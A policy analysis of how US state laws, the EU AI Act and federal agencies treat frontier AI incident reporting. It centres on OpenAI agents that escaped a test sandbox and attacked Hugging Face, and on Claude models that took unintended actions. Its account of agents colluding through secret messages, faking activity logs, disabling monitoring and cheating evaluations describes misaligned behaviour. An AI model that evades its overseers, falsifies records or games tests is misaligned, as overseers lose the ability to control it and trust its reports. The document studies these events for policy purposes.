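Each state defines a critical safety incident in the same way, as any one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
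- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

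The breach was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped OpenAI's control, which is close to what the drafters had in mind. But nobody was hurt, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. The damage was also far below $1 billion, so the breach doesn't count as a materialized catastrophic risk either. An earlier version of California's bill would have come closer to covering the breach. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments narrowed some incident categories to events that cause harm.

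That leaves the deception category. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July and found all of them uncertain.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also see the agents as simply using every available means to solve the task. At that point nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

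Sources disagree about whether the exclusion for evaluations covers the kind of test that OpenAI was running. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, took the exclusion to cover it. Arnold and Llerena thought that it arguably did not, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and the design did not include an attack on a real company. If every test counted, a developer would never have to report deception it found while testing for something else.

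Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They thought a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

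Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report in late August, when METR and Redwood Research also published their independent investigation. By then it was known that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and some 700 had joined the attack. Falsified logs are much better evidence of deception against a developer than anything Arnold and Llerena had in July. They are also relevant to whether risk increased, because agents that coordinate and hide what they did are harder to stop. Given these facts, a developer could reasonably conclude that the breach was reportable, but the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is vague enough that another could reasonably conclude that it wasn't.

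SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the critical safety incident. It's unclear how this applies if a company learns in July that its agents have attacked someone, but doesn't learn until August that they also falsified their logs. The sensible reading is that the new facts can create a new duty to report. However, a developer has little reason to raise an incident again once the state has told it that the incident isn't reportable.

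New York and Illinois would start from the same definition as California. Neither law was in force in July, but from January, officials in the three states will apply the same vague test separately, and New York or Illinois may well be stricter than California. New York's office can also make rules, and may consider requiring more information after an incident. A spokesperson for California's governor told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The act provides for an annual review, which covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. The review therefore won't necessarily address the gap that the breach exposed.

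The drafting problem affects more than one case. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone investigates. The law makes these conclusions a condition of reporting, although a report is meant to start the investigation. Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover the German wiki or the break-ins by other companies' models either. The wiki's exclusion is particularly awkward because agents there traded advice on hiding from human monitors, which is close to the conduct that the deception category describes.

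Because California decided that the event was not reportable, OpenAI can't be fined for failing to report it. But in the state's view, OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, so it can't say that the law required it to disclose, and it got no statutory protection for doing so. The public-records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a developer that tells the emergency office about an event below that threshold can't be sure that even this exemption applies.

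### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

The EU's answer depends on two questions: whether the breach was a serious incident, and whether the act covers models under test at all.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), requires one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
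- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The first two don't fit the breach. The third might if the agents took personal data, and whether the fourth does depends on how serious the theft of credentials and private code was. The act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, as DLA Piper notes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on them applied only to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category with its own reporting duty. The draft did not address the duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

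The code is easier to apply. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to act legal, the five-day category includes cyberattacks. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary understanding, and OpenAI had signed the code. OpenAI notified the Commission roughly a day after connecting the attack to its own agents, within the five-day limit. The code's reporting commitment therefore covered an event that California considered non-reportable. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, still finds a gap in the EU's rules, which require neither an independent investigation of incidents nor routine sharing of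 the lessons with other developers.

The dispute about testing is harder to settle. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so the duties in Article 55 don't apply to them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this exemption means the act doesn't cover incidents during testing.

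The plain wording of the definition supports the argument, which applies well to both OpenAI's unreleased research prototype and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behind Anthropic's January break-in.

The Commission can make several arguments in reply. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. Including that word would be odd if nothing that happens during development could count. The code's signatories also accept that they should manage risks across a model's whole life, including during development, before it reaches the market. And some of OpenAI's agents ran not on the prototype but on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. If that model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exemption for models "before they are placed on the market" is hard to apply to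 it.

These arguments are weaker for a model that never goes on sale. The two provisions are consistent if Article 55 means that a company selling a model has to deal with risks from how it developed that model. On that reading, Article 55 doesn't cover the prototype. The code doesn't solve this problem, because it is voluntary and Article 101 provides for fines when a company infringes the act itself. Based on the wording of these texts, the Commission has a much better case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the prototype. OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the breach predated the AI Office's enforcement powers.

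If the lawyers' argument prevails, the research exemption will unintentionally let a company tell the AI Office about an accident in testing without risking a fine under the act for that accident. But the company would have no duty to report it, so the Commission would depend on voluntary reports for evidence about the most capable models at the stage when companies often run them with fewer safeguards. If the Commission prevails, companies will have to report these accidents, and the Commission will be able to penalize them for what they report. Until a court or the Commission decides, a developer has to assume that a voluntary report about a test could turn out to describe an infringement.

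### A reason to assess less

Kolt and colleagues feared that a duty to disclose test results might deter testing. Arnold and Llerena explain that if a law requires a company to report only what its risk assessments find, and sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them less rigorously.

The state laws come close to this design. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can specify that schedule, while New York and Illinois give their agencies a role in setting it.

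Two developers with equally dangerous internal models could report very different results. One might spend two months trying to get its model to disable the company's monitoring, succeed in three of 40 tests, and have to include that in the summary it files with the state. The other might have two employees fill in a questionnaire and report that it found no significant risk. The attorney general could then cite the careful developer's summary to argue that the company ignored its own safety framework, and the regulator may well conclude that the careless developer's model is safer.

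The laws limit this incentive in two ways. A large developer's framework has to describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the developer can face a fine if it doesn't follow the framework. So it can't stop assessing these risks altogether without violating the framework or publicly revising it. But the developer writes the framework, and can commit to only modest assessments. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will have the same weakness. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for a detailed review of internal controls, but it doesn't set a minimum number or difficulty of tests.

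California's legislators dropped a requirement that companies publish their internal-use assessments and instead had them send confidential summaries. Confidentiality also makes a bad result less damaging to a company, but the company could still face an enforcement case.

The EU addresses the problem more directly by setting a standard for the assessments themselves. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under the code, evaluators should have enough access, staff and computing power, with a recommended minimum of 20 business days before a release, and developers should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model. A questionnaire wouldn't meet this standard. A developer can still choose tests it expects to pass, but it has less room to avoid finding evidence of risk.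 Under the research exemption, a company that never sells a model might escape both the standard and the duty to report.

In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it occurred. A team that investigates a strange log entry may therefore start the 72 hours, which it could probably avoid by deleting the log instead. The laws punish failure to report an incident, but that failure is much harder to prove when the company deliberately avoided learning what happened.

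Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than companies that don't. They suggest that laws could let developers pool and anonymize some of their reports, so that no developer is worse off for having looked for risks.

### What officials will decide

All four laws leave the important choices to officials. An attorney general may sue over a violation but doesn't have to. SB 53 ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation. A lenient official could consider a violation less severe because the company reported it promptly and candidly, but the act doesn't provide for such credit, and a strict official could refuse it. The Commission likewise "may" impose a fine, and its duty to keep fines proportionate leaves it plenty of room to reward cooperation. It can also reopen a closed case, for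 example if the company's information turns out to have been incomplete.

A developer can't tell from current laws whether reporting is safe. Officials are free to use a report against the developer that filed it, because the laws don't restrict how they use reports. They may choose not to, but the code's assurance about wrongdoing doesn't guarantee that. Companies' lawyers tend to advise on what an authority could do, and the laws are so new that there are few past decisions to show what authorities do in practice.

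Even basic facts about compliance are missing. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If California's first report contains no incidents, that could mean none met the threshold, companies read the threshold narrowly, or companies didn't report them. SB 53 doesn't require the office to include what happened afterwards to companies that reported incidents.

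## What happened to the companies after they disclosed

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have sanctioned OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents they disclosed that year. California has come closest, by suing OpenAI, and the European Commission may soon open formal investigations of both companies. The US government first threatened developers that report late, then moved towards leniency for developers that come forward.

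| Authority | Action | Date in 2026 | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | Early August | Warning that an investigation could follow |
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI | August | Investigation |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed it | September | Investigation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Told AI companies that they must disclose incidents | October | Warning |
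| European Commission | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information | October | Question |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | 16 November | Lawsuit that seeks penalties |
| European Commission | Prepared formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg | December | Possible investigation |

### The European Commission's questions

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins that both had already reported to it. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg story.

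Euronews wrote on 14 October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". A developer can receive such a request without disclosing an incident, since the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in August. Answering one still carries some risk, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

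Formal proceedings would be a bigger step. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory is about how the companies ran their tests, not when or how they reported the results. It may fail because of the AI Act's research exemption.

So far the Commission has treated the two companies almost identically, although only Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records. There is no outward sign yet that the Commission is rewarding Anthropic for looking for its own failures. It could still do so by closing Anthropic's case early or setting a lower fine, but other developers may not find out for a year or more.

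### The states' demands and California's lawsuit

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, 15 Republican attorneys general had warned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking*). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the demand covered all records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping OpenAI's controls. Such a demand makes deleting records very risky, because the company has been told that somebody may want them later, but it doesn't oblige the company to hand anything over.

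Alabama's attorney general went further and issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported this on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its detailed technical report. The early state actions were therefore a response to the basic facts of the breach, many of which Hugging Face had already published, and not to the missed warnings and attack statistics in OpenAI's report.

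California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's first announcement. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, with too little oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weaknesses.

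Bonta brought the case under two general laws much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public-nuisance provisions cover interference with rights a community shares. The state's emergency office said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but that didn't protect OpenAI from the case. SB 53's cap on fines also doesn't limit what Bonta can seek under other laws.

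Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and change its practices under a court order. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could well cost it more than the penalties.

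OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its framework for reporting misalignment. These are reasonable points, but Bonta drew some of his material from OpenAI's reports.

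### OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against it

The California case is the best available test of whether an authority will use a developer's own evidence against it. Bonta's allegations overlap with OpenAI's disclosures in several places:

- **Answers to investigators.** OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public.
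- **Published research.** In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both.
- **Earlier warnings.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the breach that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI had described several such signs in its August report.

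OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to an authority that was already investigating it, so this wasn't self-reporting. It still shows how little protection a private answer may have, because the authority put the figure in a public court filing within weeks. Confidentiality rules that stop an agency from releasing documents to journalists do little if the agency itself goes to court.

OpenAI seems to have published the research findings by choice, which makes them closer to voluntary disclosure. Regulators and other developers need this kind of evidence because other companies' agents may also be able to disable the systems that monitor them. But a lawyer at a rival developer who reads the complaint has a good argument for keeping the next such finding internal.

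Bonta also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on either account.

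The gap between 80 and 27 hurts OpenAI more than either number would alone, because it supports the claim that the company misled the public. Definitions may explain part of the gap. There is no settled standard for what counts as losing control of an agent, and OpenAI may have considered many of the unpublished incidents too minor to mention. But a developer that publishes some of its incidents gives people reason to ask how many others it has. It could avoid that problem by publishing all of them, or by publishing none if they stayed secret.

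*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, focuses on the dangers of OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" and who should pay for protection from them. Bonta's legal theory doesn't treat disclosure as the offence. OpenAI would probably have faced some legal action even if it had published much less, because Hugging Face could have told the state who attacked it. But the disclosures made the case easier to write and, quite possibly, easier to win.

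### Private lawsuits over the breach

It's unclear whether anyone has brought a private suit over the Hugging Face breach. Boone's Associated Press article mentions earlier suits by at least eight states over harm from ChatGPT, but none by Hugging Face or its customers over the breach. The article would probably have included a large private suit, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

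Hugging Face and its customers could sue. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and it had to pay for its own investigation and repairs. But it has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whose developers and customers use its platform. If it or its customers sue later, they could use OpenAI's August report and whatever comes out in the California case.

### Washington moves from threats to leniency

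President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force in late September. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The same month, AI executives signed a White House safety accord that Trump has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The Force's first case was Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, which covered the visa applications, the false police tip and other unintended actions by its models. The Force said in response that disclosing and fixing such incidents is a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relayed reporting by Axios. The Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed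 notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

This was an odd warning to give after Anthropic's report. Anthropic could perhaps have reported the incidents a week or so sooner after finding them, but the visa applications had done little harm, and the State Department might never have connected them to Anthropic. A developer that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report, so it can't be accused of reporting late. The warning therefore put more pressure on Anthropic, which had searched its logs, than on companies that hadn't.

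No sanction appears to have followed. Anthropic told the Force that the activity had stopped, and the Force turned to building a reporting system. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it gave this job to Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs. Developers are supposed to use the system to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so the October "obligation" seems to depend on political pressure.

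#### The October practices

On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the two categories in the document:

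- A control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set up to limit its task or preserve human oversight.
- A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If an outsider directs the agent's actions, for example by hiding instructions in a webpage it reads, those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

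These definitions cover much more than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that agents had taken over one of its internal servers in early July. Under the federal definition, that takeover looks like a control incident, or at least a near miss. If the practices had existed in July and OpenAI had followed them, federal agencies could have heard about the agents a week before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

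The document provides channels for sharing such events with the three agencies. It also calls for developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen controls before they resume. These steps are good engineering practice, but Hoefer warns that they also create a record of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The 15 attorneys general wanted OpenAI to preserve much the same material.

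#### The November advice on liability

By early November, the Justice Department had created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to serve as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). A week or so later, the Super Intelligence Force reportedly changed its approach, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. Officials said that existing standards for taking regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

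The evidence for this is weak. It comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of Emergent, a company that sells AI software tools. The item attributes the advice to an unnamed administration official and describes a closed-door meeting. It dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it "the Thursday meeting", which would be 12 November. The lack of an official text is a bigger problem than the dates, because a company's lawyers can't rely on a protection whose wording they haven't seen.

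Even if the account is accurate, the advice leaves a lot open:

- Agencies can decline to follow it. Emergent expects the timing to vary from one agency to another.
- It concerns liability to federal regulators, so it gives no protection against a state attorney general, the European Commission or a private claimant.
- It's unclear what happens when the 12 months end. A company that reports in the eleventh month needs to know whether an agency could penalize it in the thirteenth.
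- It applies to voluntary reports, while the Force had declared in October that reporting is an obligation. An unfriendly official could argue that a report made under an obligation isn't voluntary.
- It covers "critical security incidents". The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably qualify, but an agent that fills in a visa form might not.

The advice is still notable because the Force apparently accepted that fear of regulatory action keeps information from the government. About a month earlier, it had threatened companies that report late. Bonta sued OpenAI within days of the reported meeting, so a developer could be told by federal officials that it would benefit from candor even as its published research became part of a California lawsuit.

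#### The Justice Department memo

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how federal prosecutors will assess compliance programs, which are companies' internal arrangements for preventing and detecting violations. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026).

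The memo gives companies some encouragement to self-report. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a program that detects a problem in time for the company to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". Prosecutors may also give credit for a sensible program that failed to prevent misconduct. This can help a company when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, but the passage doesn't promise immunity or any fixed reduction. Any credit is discretionary, and the department has said that it may add to the guidance as AI develops.

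Developers may find another part of the memo more reassuring. Under the memo, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. A developer whose agents unexpectedly hack a stranger's server has less reason to fear that a prompt report will lead to a federal prosecution. Deliberately not looking for problems also becomes riskier because willful blindness counts against a company, whereas the state laws can leave a developer better off if it assesses less.

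The reassurance is weaker for repeated failures. Suppose a company's agents get online without permission in March, and the company reports it but keeps using the same test setup. In May, the agents break into a hospital's network. The company will struggle to describe the second event as unplanned, and its March report will be the easiest way to prove what it knew. It can protect itself by fixing the problem after the first event, which is what the memo is meant to encourage. But if the fix turns out to be inadequate, a prosecutor may see little difference between that and no fix.

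The memo "creates no new legal obligations", so it doesn't turn the October statement into law. The department presented it as part of its commitment to "investigate and prosecute SI misconduct". Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its task force, said companies should welcome independent testing.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A disclosure can lead to accusations of lawbreaking even when no incident has occurred. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and announced that it was the first to reach "high" on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk. Six days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, according to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, an article on the small AI news site Intelligibberish.

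The Midas Project based its argument on OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment, including deception and sabotage of safety research, once a model reached "high" in any tracked category of risk. OpenAI had given the model that rating and released it without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, an ability its tests had not found. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode thought that OpenAI was relying on the ambiguity, and that it should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it's unclear whether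 the complaint led to any action.

The allegation depended on OpenAI's own rating of the model. If the company had rated it one step lower, the Midas Project would have needed independent evidence that the model was dangerous, which is much harder to get. OpenAI had taken precautions, such as withholding full access through its developer interface and reserving high-risk uses for vetted security professionals. The complaint was legitimate, since a safety framework does little good if nobody checks whether the company follows it. But the complaint also gives developers a reason to rate borderline models lower and promise less in their frameworks.

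### Claims that Washington blocks releases

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that the US government blocks the release of some models based on criteria it hasn't specified. If this is true, at least one developer has already suffered a costly sanction. The sanction would bear directly on disclosure if officials based it on risk evidence from the developer, but that is unproven.

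Officials can also get evidence by testing models themselves. According to Emergent, the NSA and a Commerce Department center test models before release under a June executive order, and developers take part voluntarily. The government could therefore object to a release based on these tests. Developers might then be reluctant to submit models, however well their written reports were protected. Unspecified criteria would make them more reluctant, since they couldn't tell in advance which results would count against them.

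### Incidents or disclosure?

The 2026 cases allow a rough comparison between incidents that outsiders exposed and incidents that developers reported themselves.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Preservation demand, subpoenas, California lawsuit, Commission request |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | No separate action |
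| Claude models break into four organisations | Anthropic | Commission request |
| A Claude model affects real people in a UK government test | UK AI Security Institute | No action beyond the Institute's report |
| Claude models submit visa applications and a police tip | Anthropic | Super Intelligence Force's warning, police criticism |

The authorities' stated reasons mostly concern the incidents themselves. Bonta sued over unsafe testing and misleading claims, and the Commission is reportedly considering whether a company failed to assess risk. Some officials complained that disclosure was late or incomplete, but none objected to a company having disclosed.

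A developer deciding whether to report will compare disclosing with staying silent. OpenAI couldn't realistically have stayed silent in July, so its announcement probably added little to the consequences. Anthropic could have, and without its announcement the Commission would have had little reason to ask about its break-ins. The same goes for the visa applications. Officials may have pursued Anthropic because of the incidents, but they knew about the incidents because Anthropic had disclosed them.

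Self-reporting may earn better treatment, but these cases involve only two companies, so its effect can't be separated from that of severity. The Hugging Face breach drew the harshest response, and it was both the case that an outsider noticed first and the most serious of the five. Bonta might have sued OpenAI over an attack of that size even if the company had found and reported it itself.

The wiki gives ambiguous evidence of what happens to a company that keeps quiet, though it should be the best test, since OpenAI seems to have known about it for weeks before Reuters exposed it. Bonta announced his investigation in September, the same month as the Reuters story, and his complaint mentions attacks on "informational websites that are trusted and valuable resources for the public", which may include the wiki. The appearance of a cover-up may have helped persuade him, but he already had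 ample reason to investigate after the August report on Hugging Face. No authority is known to have acted over the wiki alone.

Developers that reported nothing have so far faced no known action over incidents of this kind. They may have had none to report, but Pusateri's remark that every major lab has identified the same challenge suggests otherwise. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. If another developer has an incident like Anthropic's in its logs, it has avoided the Commission's October questions and the Force's rebuke because it didn't look for the incident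 or didn't report it. A victim, an employee or a researcher may still expose it later, and no frontier developer has yet been punished severely enough for concealment to show how large that risk is.

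## Disclosure through outside evaluators

A developer can also show its risk evidence to an outside organisation that has no power to punish it. In 2026 the main examples were small research groups such as METR, which examine a company's models and records and publish what they find. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with continuing access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outside evaluators appeal to developers because evaluators can see material too sensitive to publish and then make their conclusions public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

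### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

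The evaluators got most of those transcripts only because they noted in a draft of their report that the data were incomplete. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and they revised the report substantially. A regulator can ask follow-up questions too, but a developer may treat each one as the start of a case against it.

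OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they hid what they did or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. These matters bear most on OpenAI's legal liability. California's complaint, for example, is largely about inadequate safeguards and missed warnings.

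The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the breach, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents. The agents made errors, and some went unnoticed for a while.

Their report was still more detailed than OpenAI's. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credited it with new details about how the agents communicated. The investigators found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. These agents worked together, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents had faked entries in about 7 percent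 of the transcripts, always on a small scale. The report also covers the agents' instructions, which Forlini had found missing from OpenAI's account.

OpenAI acknowledged that the inquiry had informed its analysis. After the breach, it isolated its riskier research more strictly, tightened internet access, expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and paused some training, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. It's unclear how much of this resulted from the inquiry, because OpenAI was also running its own investigation. The closest match to the investigators' findings is new training that teaches agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

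OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, which I see no reason to doubt, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure because they wouldn't need an invitation.

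### The access terms of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman later made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those for two of OpenAI's evaluators.

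| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; team size not public |
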